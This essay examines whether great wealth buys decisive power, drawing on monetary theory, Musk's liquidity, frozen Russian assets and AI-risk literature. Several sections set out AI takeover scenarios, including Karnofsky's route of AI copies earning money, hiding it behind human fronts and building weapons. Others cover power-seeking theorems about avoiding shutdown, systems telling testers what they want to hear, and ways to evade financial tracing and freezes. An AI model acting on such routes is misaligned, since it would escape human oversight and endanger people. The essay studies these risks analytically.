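# Whether financial wealth converts into decisive real-world power

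## What wealth, money and decisive power are

Financial wealth is the money value of what a person or organisation owns, less what it owes. Political thinkers have long asked whether its owners can use it to buy lasting command over other people and over unwilling governments. The question now also matters to the study of artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system that could earn or steal billions of dollars would be dangerous roughly in proportion to what it could do with the money. Skill at making money is itself a dangerous capability if money readily buys armies, laws and obedience, but it is closer to a fraud problem if money mostly buys things that the police can take back.

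In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales sets out the usual worry that systems that pursue goals might well seek money, because it helps with almost any goal (the thesis known as instrumental convergence). Since more money usually helps more, they might not stop at a modest sum. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He focuses mainly on a later step that other writers had neglected, from AI systems gaining power to humans losing it. Writers also tend to skip an earlier step, from having money to having power over anyone. Conversion here means taking that earlier step by turning money into a result that money does not itself guarantee, such as an office, a law, obedience or a working weapon.

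### Money as a claim on other people

Money is a claim, meaning a right to something that others must honour or enforce. A bank deposit is a claim on a bank, and a banknote is a looser claim on whoever will accept it next. Unlike a tool, which works for whoever holds it, a claim works only while others honour it. A thief can use a stolen bank balance only until the bank freezes the account.

The philosopher John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) gives an influential account of how such claims can exist. It separates brute facts, such as the weight of a coin, from institutional facts, such as its being worth a pound. Institutional facts have the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper counts as a five-dollar bill in the United States because people collectively accept that it does, and rights and duties come with that acceptance. So if institutions reject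 a holder, he can lose everything even though what he holds has not physically changed. But people accept money as a kind, without judging each bill. Searle pointed out that a bill that slips through a crack in the mint's floor is still money, even if nobody ever sees it. By the same reasoning, a thief's dollars still count as dollars to anyone who does not know he is a thief, so he is protected for as long as the theft stays hidden.

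Georg Friedrich Knapp, a German economist, had argued that money's acceptance depends on the state. In *The State Theory of Money* (1905), he described money as a creation of law and counted something as a state's money if the state's own pay offices would accept it. His later followers stress that people who owe taxes need the state's money, so they will work or sell goods to get it. On this view, the state decides what money is worth, even when the person holding it is in conflict with the state.

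Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, had argued for a different origin of money in *On the Origin of Money* (1892). Traders who could not barter directly accepted whichever good was easiest to resell. As more of them did so, that good became even easier to sell, until it became money without any ruler decreeing it. If Menger is right, a holder whom the state rejects can still spend anything that private traders expect to pass on. He gets worse prices but need not lose all his wealth. This description fits gold and Bitcoin fairly well, but not bank deposits or registered shares, because a named institution keeps the record of ownership and can change it.

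India came close to testing these ideas on 8 November 2016, when the prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up about 86 per cent of the country's cash by value. Holders had until 30 December to deposit them in bank accounts, where a very large deposit invited questions from the tax authorities. Notes left outside the banks lost their value as money by decree, which fits Knapp's view. The trading that followed fits Menger's: before the deadline, brokers bought old notes at a discount and deposited them through other people's accounts. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, later reported that more than 99 per cent of the cancelled notes had come back, although the government had expected a good part of the hoarded cash never to reappear. Much of that money was honest, so the figure does not measure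 how much illicit cash escaped. It does suggest that a state can cancel a kind of money overnight and still struggle to single out the holders it disapproves of when hundreds of millions of other people hold the same notes. An AI system with stolen funds would similarly be fairly safe until a bank could tell its money apart from everyone else's.

### Net worth, spendable money and control

Published estimates of great fortunes measure net worth, which for most billionaires is a share price multiplied by a number of shares. Net worth differs from both liquidity and control. Liquidity is how quickly, and at what loss, the owner could turn an asset into spendable money. Control is the right to decide what happens to the asset, and in a company it depends on votes.

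The largest fortune of 2026 shows that a person can have great wealth but hold little of it as money. Forbes estimated the net worth of Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, at $890 billion on 1 December, according to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). Musk had said in February that cash was less than 0.1 per cent of his wealth and that nearly all the rest was shares in the two companies, as the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt reported in *Ar „SpaceX“ debiutas biržoje pavers Eloną Muską trilijonieriumi?* At that proportion, a fortune of $890 billion would include less than $890 million in cash.

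Musk could raise about $144 billion by selling SpaceX shares in the twelve months from December 2026, if the price and trading volume stay at their 2 December levels. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026, and Musk agreed not to sell his for 366 days, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). He therefore can't sell any before mid-June 2027 unless the underwriters consent. After that, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 144 limits a company insider's sales in any three months to 1 per cent of the class of shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater, as Securities Law Blog explained in *Rule 144* (2025). For SpaceX the weekly volume is much larger. On 2 December the price was $139.87 and average trading was about 102.7 million shares a day, according to MarketBeat's *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Shares Up 1.7%*. Five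 days of trading at that rate is about 514 million shares, worth $72 billion, and Musk could sell that amount twice between mid-June and early December 2027.

Musk could avoid the cap by registering his shares for a public offering, but he would still need buyers. SpaceX's listing raised about $75 billion and was the largest in history, according to Distractify's *Elon Musk Is Worth More Than $1 Trillion*. Each three-month allowance under the cap is nearly as large as that listing.

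According to Diena.lt, Musk owned about 12 per cent of Tesla shortly before the SpaceX listing, when Tesla was worth $1.58 trillion. That puts his stake at about $190 billion. Suppose, generously, that he sells all of it within the year.

Large sales would change the share prices, which all of this assumes stay fixed. SpaceX warned investors that such sales, or even the expectation of them, could lower its share price. There is little evidence on how far. In August 2026 up to 911.5 million shares belonging to employees and early investors became saleable. The price fell almost 14 per cent the day before and rose 6 per cent on the day, according to Scripps News' *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today. Here's what to know*, but a disappointing earnings report had come out that same week, so the effect of selling cannot be isolated. As a rule of thumb from research on large institutional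 orders, the price moves by roughly the stock's normal daily swing multiplied by the square root of (order size ÷ daily volume). With an assumed daily swing of 4 per cent, an order of five days' volume moves the price by 0.04 × √5, or about 9 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because the orders behind that rule were far smaller and did not come from a founder whose selling other investors would take as a warning.

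The rough estimate below assumes that both stocks fall by 10 per cent and that long-term gains are taxed at the top federal rate of 23.8 per cent.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated net worth | about $900 billion |
| Cash already in hand | under $0.9 billion |
| SpaceX shares saleable by December 2027, price unchanged | $144 billion |
| Whole Tesla stake, price unchanged | $190 billion |
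| Both sales, after a 10 per cent price fall and tax | about $230 billion |

So about a quarter of the headline fortune is spendable within the year on generous assumptions, and the SpaceX part of that quarter is spendable only in the second half of the year. In 2024 only the United States and China spent more than that on their armed forces. The remaining three-quarters would shrink in the meantime, since each dollar off SpaceX's share price takes about $6.4 billion off Musk's net worth, according to IBTimes UK's *Trillionaire Elon Musk Makes $6.4 Billion Every Time SpaceX Stock Rises*. Paper wealth can also disappear without anyone spending it. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that Forbes put his net worth at $1.45 trillion on 16 June 2026 and at $962 billion eight days later.

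The sales would end Musk's vote at Tesla, where each share has one vote, but would barely reduce his control of SpaceX. Most of his SpaceX shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each and become ordinary one-vote shares when sold. Going by the holdings that IBTimes UK gave after the listing, he has about 84 per cent of the votes. If he sold his one-vote shares first, selling a billion shares would bring him down to about 82 per cent, and he would have to sell some 4.9 billion, three-quarters of his stake, before he fell below half. Borrowing against Class B shares would also reduce his votes, because a share loses its extra votes when it is pledged to a lender. SpaceX's filing also includes a block of 1.3 billion shares that Musk may vote but has not yet earned and cannot sell, which gives him control without liquidity. Diena.lt reported that one condition attached to his SpaceX pay is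 a permanent colony of at least a million people.

### Four sources of power

Bales, like much of the AI literature, first uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, and money is his first example. By that definition the rich are powerful, whatever the evidence about elections or armies. He then distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not, an idea he takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl. Billionaires clearly have plenty of power-to, so the dispute is about how much power-over they have, especially over people who resist and can call on a state for help.

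In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of such power. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe, value and celebrate together. Economic power comes from organising production and exchange, military power from organised violence, and political power from a state's central regulation of a territory. People often trade one for another, but the four are more independent than the single word "power" suggests. A general on a middling salary commands thousands of armed people, while a property magnate a hundred times richer has no authority to give them orders.

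In Mann's terms, financial wealth belongs to the economic source of power, and converting it means using it to gain power from one of the other three sources. Mann also argued that the many obey the few largely because the few already have an organisation and the many would have to build one. This is a reason to expect money to need complements, meaning inputs without which it achieves little, such as organisation, legitimacy, skill and time.

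### Four grades of power, and the decisive kind

People can also have very different amounts of power, and those arguing about the rich often shift from claiming a small amount to claiming a large one. Distinguishing four grades of power helps to avoid this.

Access means being heard, as when a minister takes a donor's call. Influence means changing some decisions, as when a trade association gets a depreciation clause in a tax bill rewritten.

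Wealth defence means blocking measures that threaten one's own fortune. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters treats it as the central business of the very rich in *Oligarchy* (2011). Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had spent $102 million by October 2026 against a proposed Californian tax on billionaires that could cost him $13 billion, according to a Fortune headline that ran beside Burleigh (2026), *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*. If the money stops the tax, that is wealth defence, but it would not show that Brin could get the same voters to pass a law of his choosing, which takes much more power than blocking one.

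Control is the ability to decide an outcome against organised opposition. Musk has it inside SpaceX, where he can win an ordinary shareholder vote even if every other shareholder votes against him. A magnate would have it outside a company if he could install a mayor over the objections of the other parties, the unions and the press. Someone who gets his way on a question nobody else contests has shown influence at most, however much he paid.

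Even control may be temporary. Musk's control rests on a corporate charter and Texas company law, and legislatures and courts can change what both mean. Writers on AI usually describe a stronger kind of power with a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete domination of the world. A holder that never uses its lead this way still has the advantage.

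Decisive power, as used here, is control that rivals, including the state, can no longer reverse. This definition keeps Bostrom's idea that rivals can no longer catch up, but drops the global scale because world domination is too high a standard for judging bankers, drug cartels or oligarchs, none of whom came near it. A person or a machine could hold decisive power over a single country. At the largest scale, it would amount to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require the AI to be in an extremely strong position, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

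Bank balances and shares have value only while banks, registrars and courts honour them. Someone trying to buy decisive power intends to stop depending on most of these institutions. The buyer therefore has to convert the money into something that works without their consent, such as weapons or loyal followers, before they realise what it is for and refuse to cooperate.

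## The view that wealth converts into power of almost every kind

Many writers on AI risk expect a capable AI system to be able to convert wealth into power. They treat money as one example of the resources that help an agent do almost anything.

### From matter and energy to money

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that every action and computation uses space, time, matter and energy, so a system with nearly any goal will do better with more of them. He thought this would push a system towards trade, but also towards theft and fraud unless its designers gave it goals that ruled those out.

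The usual form of the idea comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue things such as survival, better reasoning, better technology and resources, because these would raise their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. People often accumulate wealth for comfort or status, which might mean nothing to a machine. Bostrom argued that a machine would still have reason to want more than a modest amount, because advanced technology could turn raw resources into almost anything.

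This works well for matter and energy, but money is only a claim that its holder must first exchange for something useful. Bostrom added that step in *Superintelligence*. He listed economic productivity among six "cognitive superpowers" that could help a system take over, because the wealth it generated could buy influence, services and computer hardware.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a longer list of mechanisms in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It includes money, hacking, computing power, human labour, social influence and new technology. Carlsmith treats it as obvious that money helps. Money is valuable largely because it converts easily into the other items, since a system with money can hire people and rent computers. But Carlsmith does not think that every bid for power would succeed. In his example of a failure that is easy to correct, a laboratory notices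 a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to deal with. He names several constraints on success, which depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's abilities.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, gives the most detailed account of how money could lead to victory. Karnofsky assumes AI systems no cleverer than skilled people. On the estimates he uses, whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. Many copies could work as software engineers or financial traders, and he writes that "it seems quite possible for them to amass huge amounts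 of resources quickly". They could spend their earnings on more hardware to run more copies, which would earn more.

Karnofsky also explains how the systems might keep what they earned. They would recruit human allies, tell them how to make money, and have them rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the authorities would see a human-owned business. Using this business as cover, the systems would design weapons and build military equipment until other countries hesitated to attack the site, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries. In Mann's terms, this would secretly convert economic power into military power.

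### Free options cannot hurt

Underneath these scenarios lies a simple piece of mathematics, which Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out with its conditions. Let Π₁ be the set of plans an agent could carry out without some resource, and Π₂ the set it could carry out with it. Let V(π) be the expected value of plan π by the agent's own standard. If Π₂ contains every plan in Π₁, and the old plans are still available at no extra cost and worth as much as before, then

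best V(π) in Π₂ ≥ best V(π) in Π₁.

An extra resource cannot leave an agent worse off, because the agent can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. This holds for any goal, which is why the argument seems so general. But the agent may do no better with the resource than without it. For example, a larger bank balance would not help a chess program whose only goal was to win the game in progress.

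The condition about cost matters a great deal when the resource is money. Suppose a system has a 30 per cent chance of reaching its goal with what it has, and would have a 50 per cent chance with an extra billion dollars. If it can get the money without risk, it should. But if raising the money carries a probability q of discovery and shutdown, its chance of success becomes (1 − q) × 50 per cent, which beats 30 per cent only if q is below 40 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that acquiring resources takes time and may provoke responses, and that a fair comparison has to include both.

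### What the power-seeking theorems add

The inequality applies to one agent with one goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues asked how many goals favour keeping options open, and in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) they proved an answer for a simplified kind of world. An agent moves step by step among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1. The power of a state s is then

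Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent could collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power should reflect only what the agent can do next. E averages over the goals the agent might have, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state is powerful if an agent there could do well whatever its goal.

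Their main results compare two states, where the futures open from one include a relabelled copy of the futures open from the other. The state with more options has at least as much power for most goals, and moving to it tends to be optimal. To define "most", they take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards in every possible way, and count the shuffles that favour each choice. For example, a patient agent may have to choose between switching itself off for ever and entering a room where it can settle in one of two states. Three different rewards can be assigned to the off state and the two room states in six ways. In four of the six, the largest reward is in the room, so two-thirds of the goals favour staying on.

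So the theorems bear most directly on shutdown, which closes off every option but one. On wealth, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Their model includes no sellers, banks or police with goals of their own, so it can't show what a fortune would buy.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He assumes that we know nothing about the agent's goals except that it has some. If one position offers everything another offers and something more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money,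 energy and computing power might widen the range in this way, but concedes that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

The idealisation is large for money. To widen the range in every direction, money would have to improve the holder's chances of getting even things that other people refuse to sell, such as a government's surrender. The sceptics dispute that money can do this, so the theorem cannot settle the matter for them.

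Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. A veto rules out one and leaves the other nine at about 11 per cent each. A boost raises one to 25 per cent and leaves the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers the veto, while one that cares only about achieving one outcome prefers the boost. A conspicuous fortune may be like the boost. It would suit a system with one ambitious aim, but a system that mainly wanted to avoid shutdown might do better poor and unnoticed.

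### From useful to pursued

Bostrom argued that because resources are useful, agents will pursue them. Thorstad (2026) objects to this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. The argument for catastrophe holds only if agents that seek such control are common.

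Thorstad doubts that counting shuffled goals can show this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do greatly raises the share of shuffles that favour crime without changing his character.

He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rooms do, so by the same theorems most goals would favour going in. Either designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents retire, or the number of states is a poor guide to what real agents will do. I think — 

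and Tarsney's own caveats point the same way — that the number of states is a poor guide.

Thorstad's case against badly misaligned systems rests on weaker evidence. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But Carlsmith had already argued that a capable system would understand what its testers hoped to see, whether or not it shared their aims. A good answer to a hypothetical question shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but not what it would do with real opportunities.

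Tarsney replies to such doubts that, if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. Even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be reason enough to worry. But he does not claim that the goals of real systems will resemble random draws, and how closely they do depends on how well training works.

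Some holders of wealth will want power whatever the theorems imply about the rest. A billionaire who wishes to rule already has the motive, as does a system whose owner has told it to help him rule. Whether their wealth would convert into enough power to succeed is a separate question.

### From pursued to decisive

Sienicki and Sienicki treat resources as one of several things that shape a system's effective power, along with its cognitive abilities, its autonomy, the authority people have delegated to it, and its coordination with other actors. Surrounding institutions may also restrain the system. They give no formula for combining these factors, and they say that more of any one does not necessarily increase effective power. Money may be irrelevant to a task, or the holder may have no practical way to use it. They also ask for separate evidence at each step of a path to catastrophe, since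 showing that a system could cause serious harm does not show that people could never recover.

Karnofsky's route has at least five such steps: earning the money, hiding it, recruiting allies, building weapons and deterring an attack. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time. Millions of copies of the systems could improve those odds by trying more than once and by different methods, but each failure they didn't hide would warn their opponents, which would reduce the odds.

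Money also has a limited role in this route. It pays for servers, property and front men, but the weapons are what would deter a government from attacking. Without the weapons research, the systems would have a rich company and some hidden computers, which a government could raid once it found out about them. Karnofsky's scenario therefore supports the claim that wealth would speed up a takeover by systems already capable of one, but it gives much less support to the idea that wealth could make up for missing abilities.

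An agent's motive for seeking wealth is also not evidence that wealth is enough for decisive power. Tarsney finds that agents are most predictably drawn to power when they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. He thinks instrumental convergence may tell us relatively little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for that much power and trying to get it is risky. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will accumulate money to dominate the world must therefore first show that domination is within reach.

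### Getting rich instead of taking over

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the economics of AI, accepts that money is useful for almost everything. He argues that if AI systems can own property and sell their labour, they can buy what they want. A system that cares only about paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips, and both it and its employer would gain. A far more skilled system would earn far higher wages, so he concludes that greater ability alone would give it no reason to turn violent.

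Takeover, by contrast, is risky. The plot may fail, the plotters may be punished, and every ally they recruit makes exposure more likely. War also sacrifices wealth that trade would have created. Barnett adds that AI systems would have their own reasons to protect property rights. Each generation will become obsolete in turn, and a system that helps rob weak owners today sets a precedent for being robbed itself later. Humans, who start with most of the capital, could live comfortably on the returns.

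*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) offers a way to test this view. In its basic model, a superintelligent system that puts no weight on human welfare wants zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and the humans can punish a theft or tolerate it. The system does best if it steals without being punished, because it avoids the purchase price. Honest trade is its second-best outcome, and punished theft is its worst. The system therefore trades only if it expects theft to be punished, and the threat of punishment is believable only if the humans would be better off punishing theft than tolerating it.

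In Thompson's basic model the system can't evade punishment, but a real thief might. Suppose trade is worth 6 to the system, unpunished theft 10 and punished theft −5. If the probability of punishment is p, theft is worth 10 − 15p on average, which is more than trade when p is below about 27 per cent. Barnett is right that lawful accumulation can satisfy a system with strange goals, but on this account the accumulation stays lawful because of courts and police.

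Thompson then weakens the humans' position and finds that disaster still does not follow automatically. If several systems compete, people can flee from the greediest. If one system has everybody trapped but is patient, it takes only part of what they produce so that they keep producing. If it has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and a patient system will then pay in advance for goods that do not yet exist. The worst outcome requires that humans have no credible sanctions and no exit, and that the system be short-sighted. This is some comfort about survival, but the second of these worlds is very different from Barnett's, because its people live under a ruler who taxes them as it likes.

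If AI systems could defeat humanity entirely, Karnofsky would by default expect them to run the world according to their own goals, and would not count on a compromise.

Barnett's peaceful order therefore depends on how well wealth converts into power. If a rich system could buy enough lawyers, politicians and security to make punishment unlikely, years of honest trade would eventually free it from the need to be honest. If money does not buy that kind of protection, the order is much more stable. Lawful money might even convert into power better than stolen money, because no bank or court would have grounds to freeze it.

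### Why larger fortunes buy more politics

The same view is applied to human billionaires, and the economist Paul Krugman illustrated it with simple arithmetic in his newsletter in 2026. Suppose that spending $1 billion on political influence would raise a rich person's wealth by 1 per cent. Someone with $30 billion would gain $300 million, a net loss of $700 million. Someone with $300 billion would gain $3 billion, three times the outlay. The spending would break even for someone with $100 billion.

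Krugman takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that concentrated interests organise better than scattered ones. Ten people with $30 billion each would together gain the same $3 billion from the same $1 billion campaign, but none would pay for it alone, and each would rather the other nine did. One person with the whole $300 billion would not have this problem. On this argument, the same total wealth buys more political influence when fewer people hold it.

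The example is hypothetical, and its result depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent gain. It fits policies whose value grows with the size of a fortune, such as a lower tax on wealth, better than it fits a single government contract. It also assumes that the campaign succeeds, though spending can be worthwhile even when success is unlikely if the stakes are large enough. Brin's $102 million against a tax that could cost him $13 billion would be a good bet if it raised his chance of winning by more than about 0.8 percentage points. So heavy spending by the very rich shows that they think they have a chance, but the money may still have quite a small effect.

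Krugman gives two further reasons why great fortunes bring power. First, only the very richest people can make some purchases. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, and only Bill Gates had that much on Forbes's list twenty years earlier. Second, the rich can pay to change the rules in ways that make money more powerful. Krugman thinks their long support for conservative institutions such as the Federalist Society, a lawyers' network, helped bring about *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that let outside groups spend without limit on elections. If he is right, each political victory can reduce the amount the rich must spend to win the next.

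He supports this with figures on campaign money. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of American billionaires rose by 85 per cent, from 404 to 748, while their share of political contributions rose by 1,700 per cent. But *Citizens United* loosened the rules at the start of the period, so some of the increase in their share may be due to that change rather than to larger fortunes. The figures also measure how much billionaires gave, rather than what they got in return.

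Some of that spending was never meant to earn a return. Krugman thinks Musk reshaped Twitter to suit his values, not to increase his fortune. A buyer who wants a political result for its own sake can ignore the $100 billion threshold and spend until the money runs out. An AI system that sought money only as a means to something else would be such a buyer.

Even so, the power Krugman describes is not decisive. He points out that Franklin Roosevelt declared war on "organized money" in 1936 and won, using progressive taxes and mass unionisation to reduce both the fortunes and their political influence. He thinks Americans could do so again.

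## The sceptical view of money's power, and the conditional view

Sceptics doubt that an AI system, or anyone else, could turn a fortune into control over people who resist. They argue, on separate grounds, that money takes effect slowly, is easy to trace and can be confiscated. Others take a conditional view, between the sceptics and the writers who expect money to convert into almost anything. They think money greatly strengthens people who already have organisation, legitimacy and skill, but does little for people who lack them.

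### Money is slow

A rich buyer can take over an existing office block in weeks, but has to wait for anything that nobody has made yet. A new chip factory needs permits, a building, machines that may have a long waiting list, and engineers who know how to run them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith cites a 2010 article in which the technologist Ramez Naam argued that hardware development includes physical steps that must happen in order, however clever the designers are.

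In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool argued that a firm has to build its reputation and research skill over years, and that a bigger budget often fails to speed this up. They compared the firm to business students, who may learn less on a one-year course than on a two-year course, even if the school doubles everything except the time.

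Hiring can even cause delay. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and more pairs of people may have to coordinate. A team of 10 has 45 pairs, while a team of 20 has 190. Some tasks cannot be divided at all, such as bearing a child, which Brooks wrote "takes nine months, no matter how many women are assigned".

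An AI system might escape some of these limits. Carlsmith suggests that copies of one system could coordinate much better than human groups, and a copy needs no training. But the copies would still have to wait for concrete to set and officials to sign permits. Buying a company with its staff also saves time, although the staff can leave.

### Money is traceable

Large payments usually pass through bank accounts tied to a name. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and any activity they find suspicious. The few firms that sell chip-making machines also know where they deliver them. Carlsmith expects monitoring at banks, factories and computing centres, and notes that research and manufacturing can need large and "quite noticeable" infrastructure. A holder who hides the money may therefore still be detected through purchases.

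Stolen cryptocurrency shows both the strength and the limits of this claim. In 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein stole about 120,000 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. Bitcoin's ledger of transfers is public, which made the coins hard to spend, and in more than five years he moved only about a fifth of them out of his original wallet. In February 2022 American investigators who had followed the transfers found his passwords in an online account and seized the rest, by then worth $3.6 billion.

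North Korea has done better. Hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a week. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace more than two-thirds of the money, but that less than 4 per cent was frozen. Tracing stolen money is of limited use when a state protects the thieves.

### Money is confiscable

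The largest test of the third claim involved Russia. Within days of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and their allies barred Russia's central bank from using about $300 billion of reserves held abroad. Russia still legally owned the assets, but the institutions holding them stopped carrying out its instructions, and its nuclear arsenal did not help it get them back.

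About €210 billion of these reserves is in the EU, according to Fakti.bg's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations*. Nearly all of that is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (Powers, 2026) reports that it held €204 billion in September 2026. The EU made the freeze indefinite in December 2025, and it also takes most of the income from the assets. Euroclear has handed over €8 billion since July 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues, costing Euroclear hundreds of millions* (2026). This money goes towards repaying a €45 billion loan that the G7 countries made to Ukraine in 2024, according to the Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026).

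Even so, by late November 2026 the EU had not confiscated the Russian assets themselves. EU leaders failed to agree on a plan to use them in December 2025, when the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, objected to the legal risk and the danger to financial stability. Edwin De Pauw, a managing director at Euroclear, told the European Parliament on 19 November 2026 that it was still not clear from the ideas discussed since then how to support Ukraine while keeping markets stable. The European Commission had just proposed to lend Ukraine another €45 billion instead. The EU's ambassador in Kyiv, Katarína Mathernová, said that adding the assets to talks on the EU's next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). The EU still reserves the right to use the assets to repay its lending if Russia refuses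 to pay reparations.

The sceptics are therefore right that a claim can become useless to its owner almost overnight. But taking it permanently is harder, because other foreign investors may fear for their own money. Enforcing the freeze on Russian assets also costs money. The Kyiv Independent put Euroclear's direct costs from sanctions on Russia and Russian countermeasures at €233 million in 2026, most of it set aside for claims in Russian courts. A private thief would have less protection than Russia, since courts routinely confiscate the proceeds of crime, and doing so would not frighten investors. States have also seized the assets of lawful billionaires at home.

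### An AI system cannot own anything

A billionaire whose account is frozen can at least go to court, but an AI system cannot because it lacks legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts and sue. People and companies have this capacity, but no major legal system grants it to software. Utah passed a law in 2024 forbidding its public bodies to recognise an AI system as a legal person.

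So whatever an AI system earns belongs to someone else, such as its developer or a customer, who can legally take the money. The law would therefore have to change before Barnett's peaceful order, in which AI systems own property and sell their labour, could begin.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has described a possible way round the problem. Someone sets up a limited liability company, binds it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The company is a legal person and would keep its property, with the program in charge. But many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and no court has yet upheld Bayern's idea. A judge could also freeze such a company's account as easily as any other company's.

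### Four replies to the sceptics

The usual reply is that the holder can hide behind other people. Karnofsky's scenario relies on human allies who own the servers and property, and Carlsmith mentions shell companies and systems that impersonate humans. This makes the holder harder to trace but creates a principal-agent problem: it is hard to make hired people serve the holder's interests when the holder cannot fully watch or punish them. The front man is the legal owner, so he can keep the money. A hidden AI system could threaten to expose him, but the investigators who came for him might find the system too.

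Another way to protect wealth from a freeze is to hold bearer assets, which belong in practice to whoever has them. Russia kept its gold in its own vaults, so the freeze did not reach it. But bearer assets are hard to spend on large purchases. A billion dollars in $100 notes weighs ten tonnes, and sellers of land or advanced chips generally want a bank transfer.

The holder could also spend the money before anyone notices. Suppose the authorities have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding and freezing it, and a purchase takes n months. The chance of completing the purchase is 0.95ⁿ. This is about 90 per cent for a two-month purchase, such as renting servers, but only 29 per cent for one that takes two years, such as building a factory. The sceptics' claims therefore strengthen each other, because slow spending gives investigators more time. Early spending is also most useful when it buys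 something the state cannot take back, such as knowledge that has spread, rather than something easy to seize, such as a factory.

The last reply is that a state may spare an owner whose company it needs. Donald Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts in June 2025, after he and Elon Musk quarrelled in public. Officials then reviewed the contracts and found most of them vital to the Defense Department and NASA, the Wall Street Journal reported. SpaceX's rockets protected Musk in a way that an equal fortune in government bonds would not have.

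### Money as a multiplier

The conditional view treats this as the general pattern, in which money works through other things its holder has. Carlsmith comes close to this view when he calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", especially on large scales. He also warns that a system better than the best individual workers may still be weaker than the best human organisations, which will have their own advanced technology.

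The engineer Eric Drexler distinguished "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by today's standards. It becomes a superpower only if its holder has far more of it than anyone else. A billion-dollar campaign fund, for example, is an enormous capability, but it gives its owner much less power over an opponent who also has a billion dollars.

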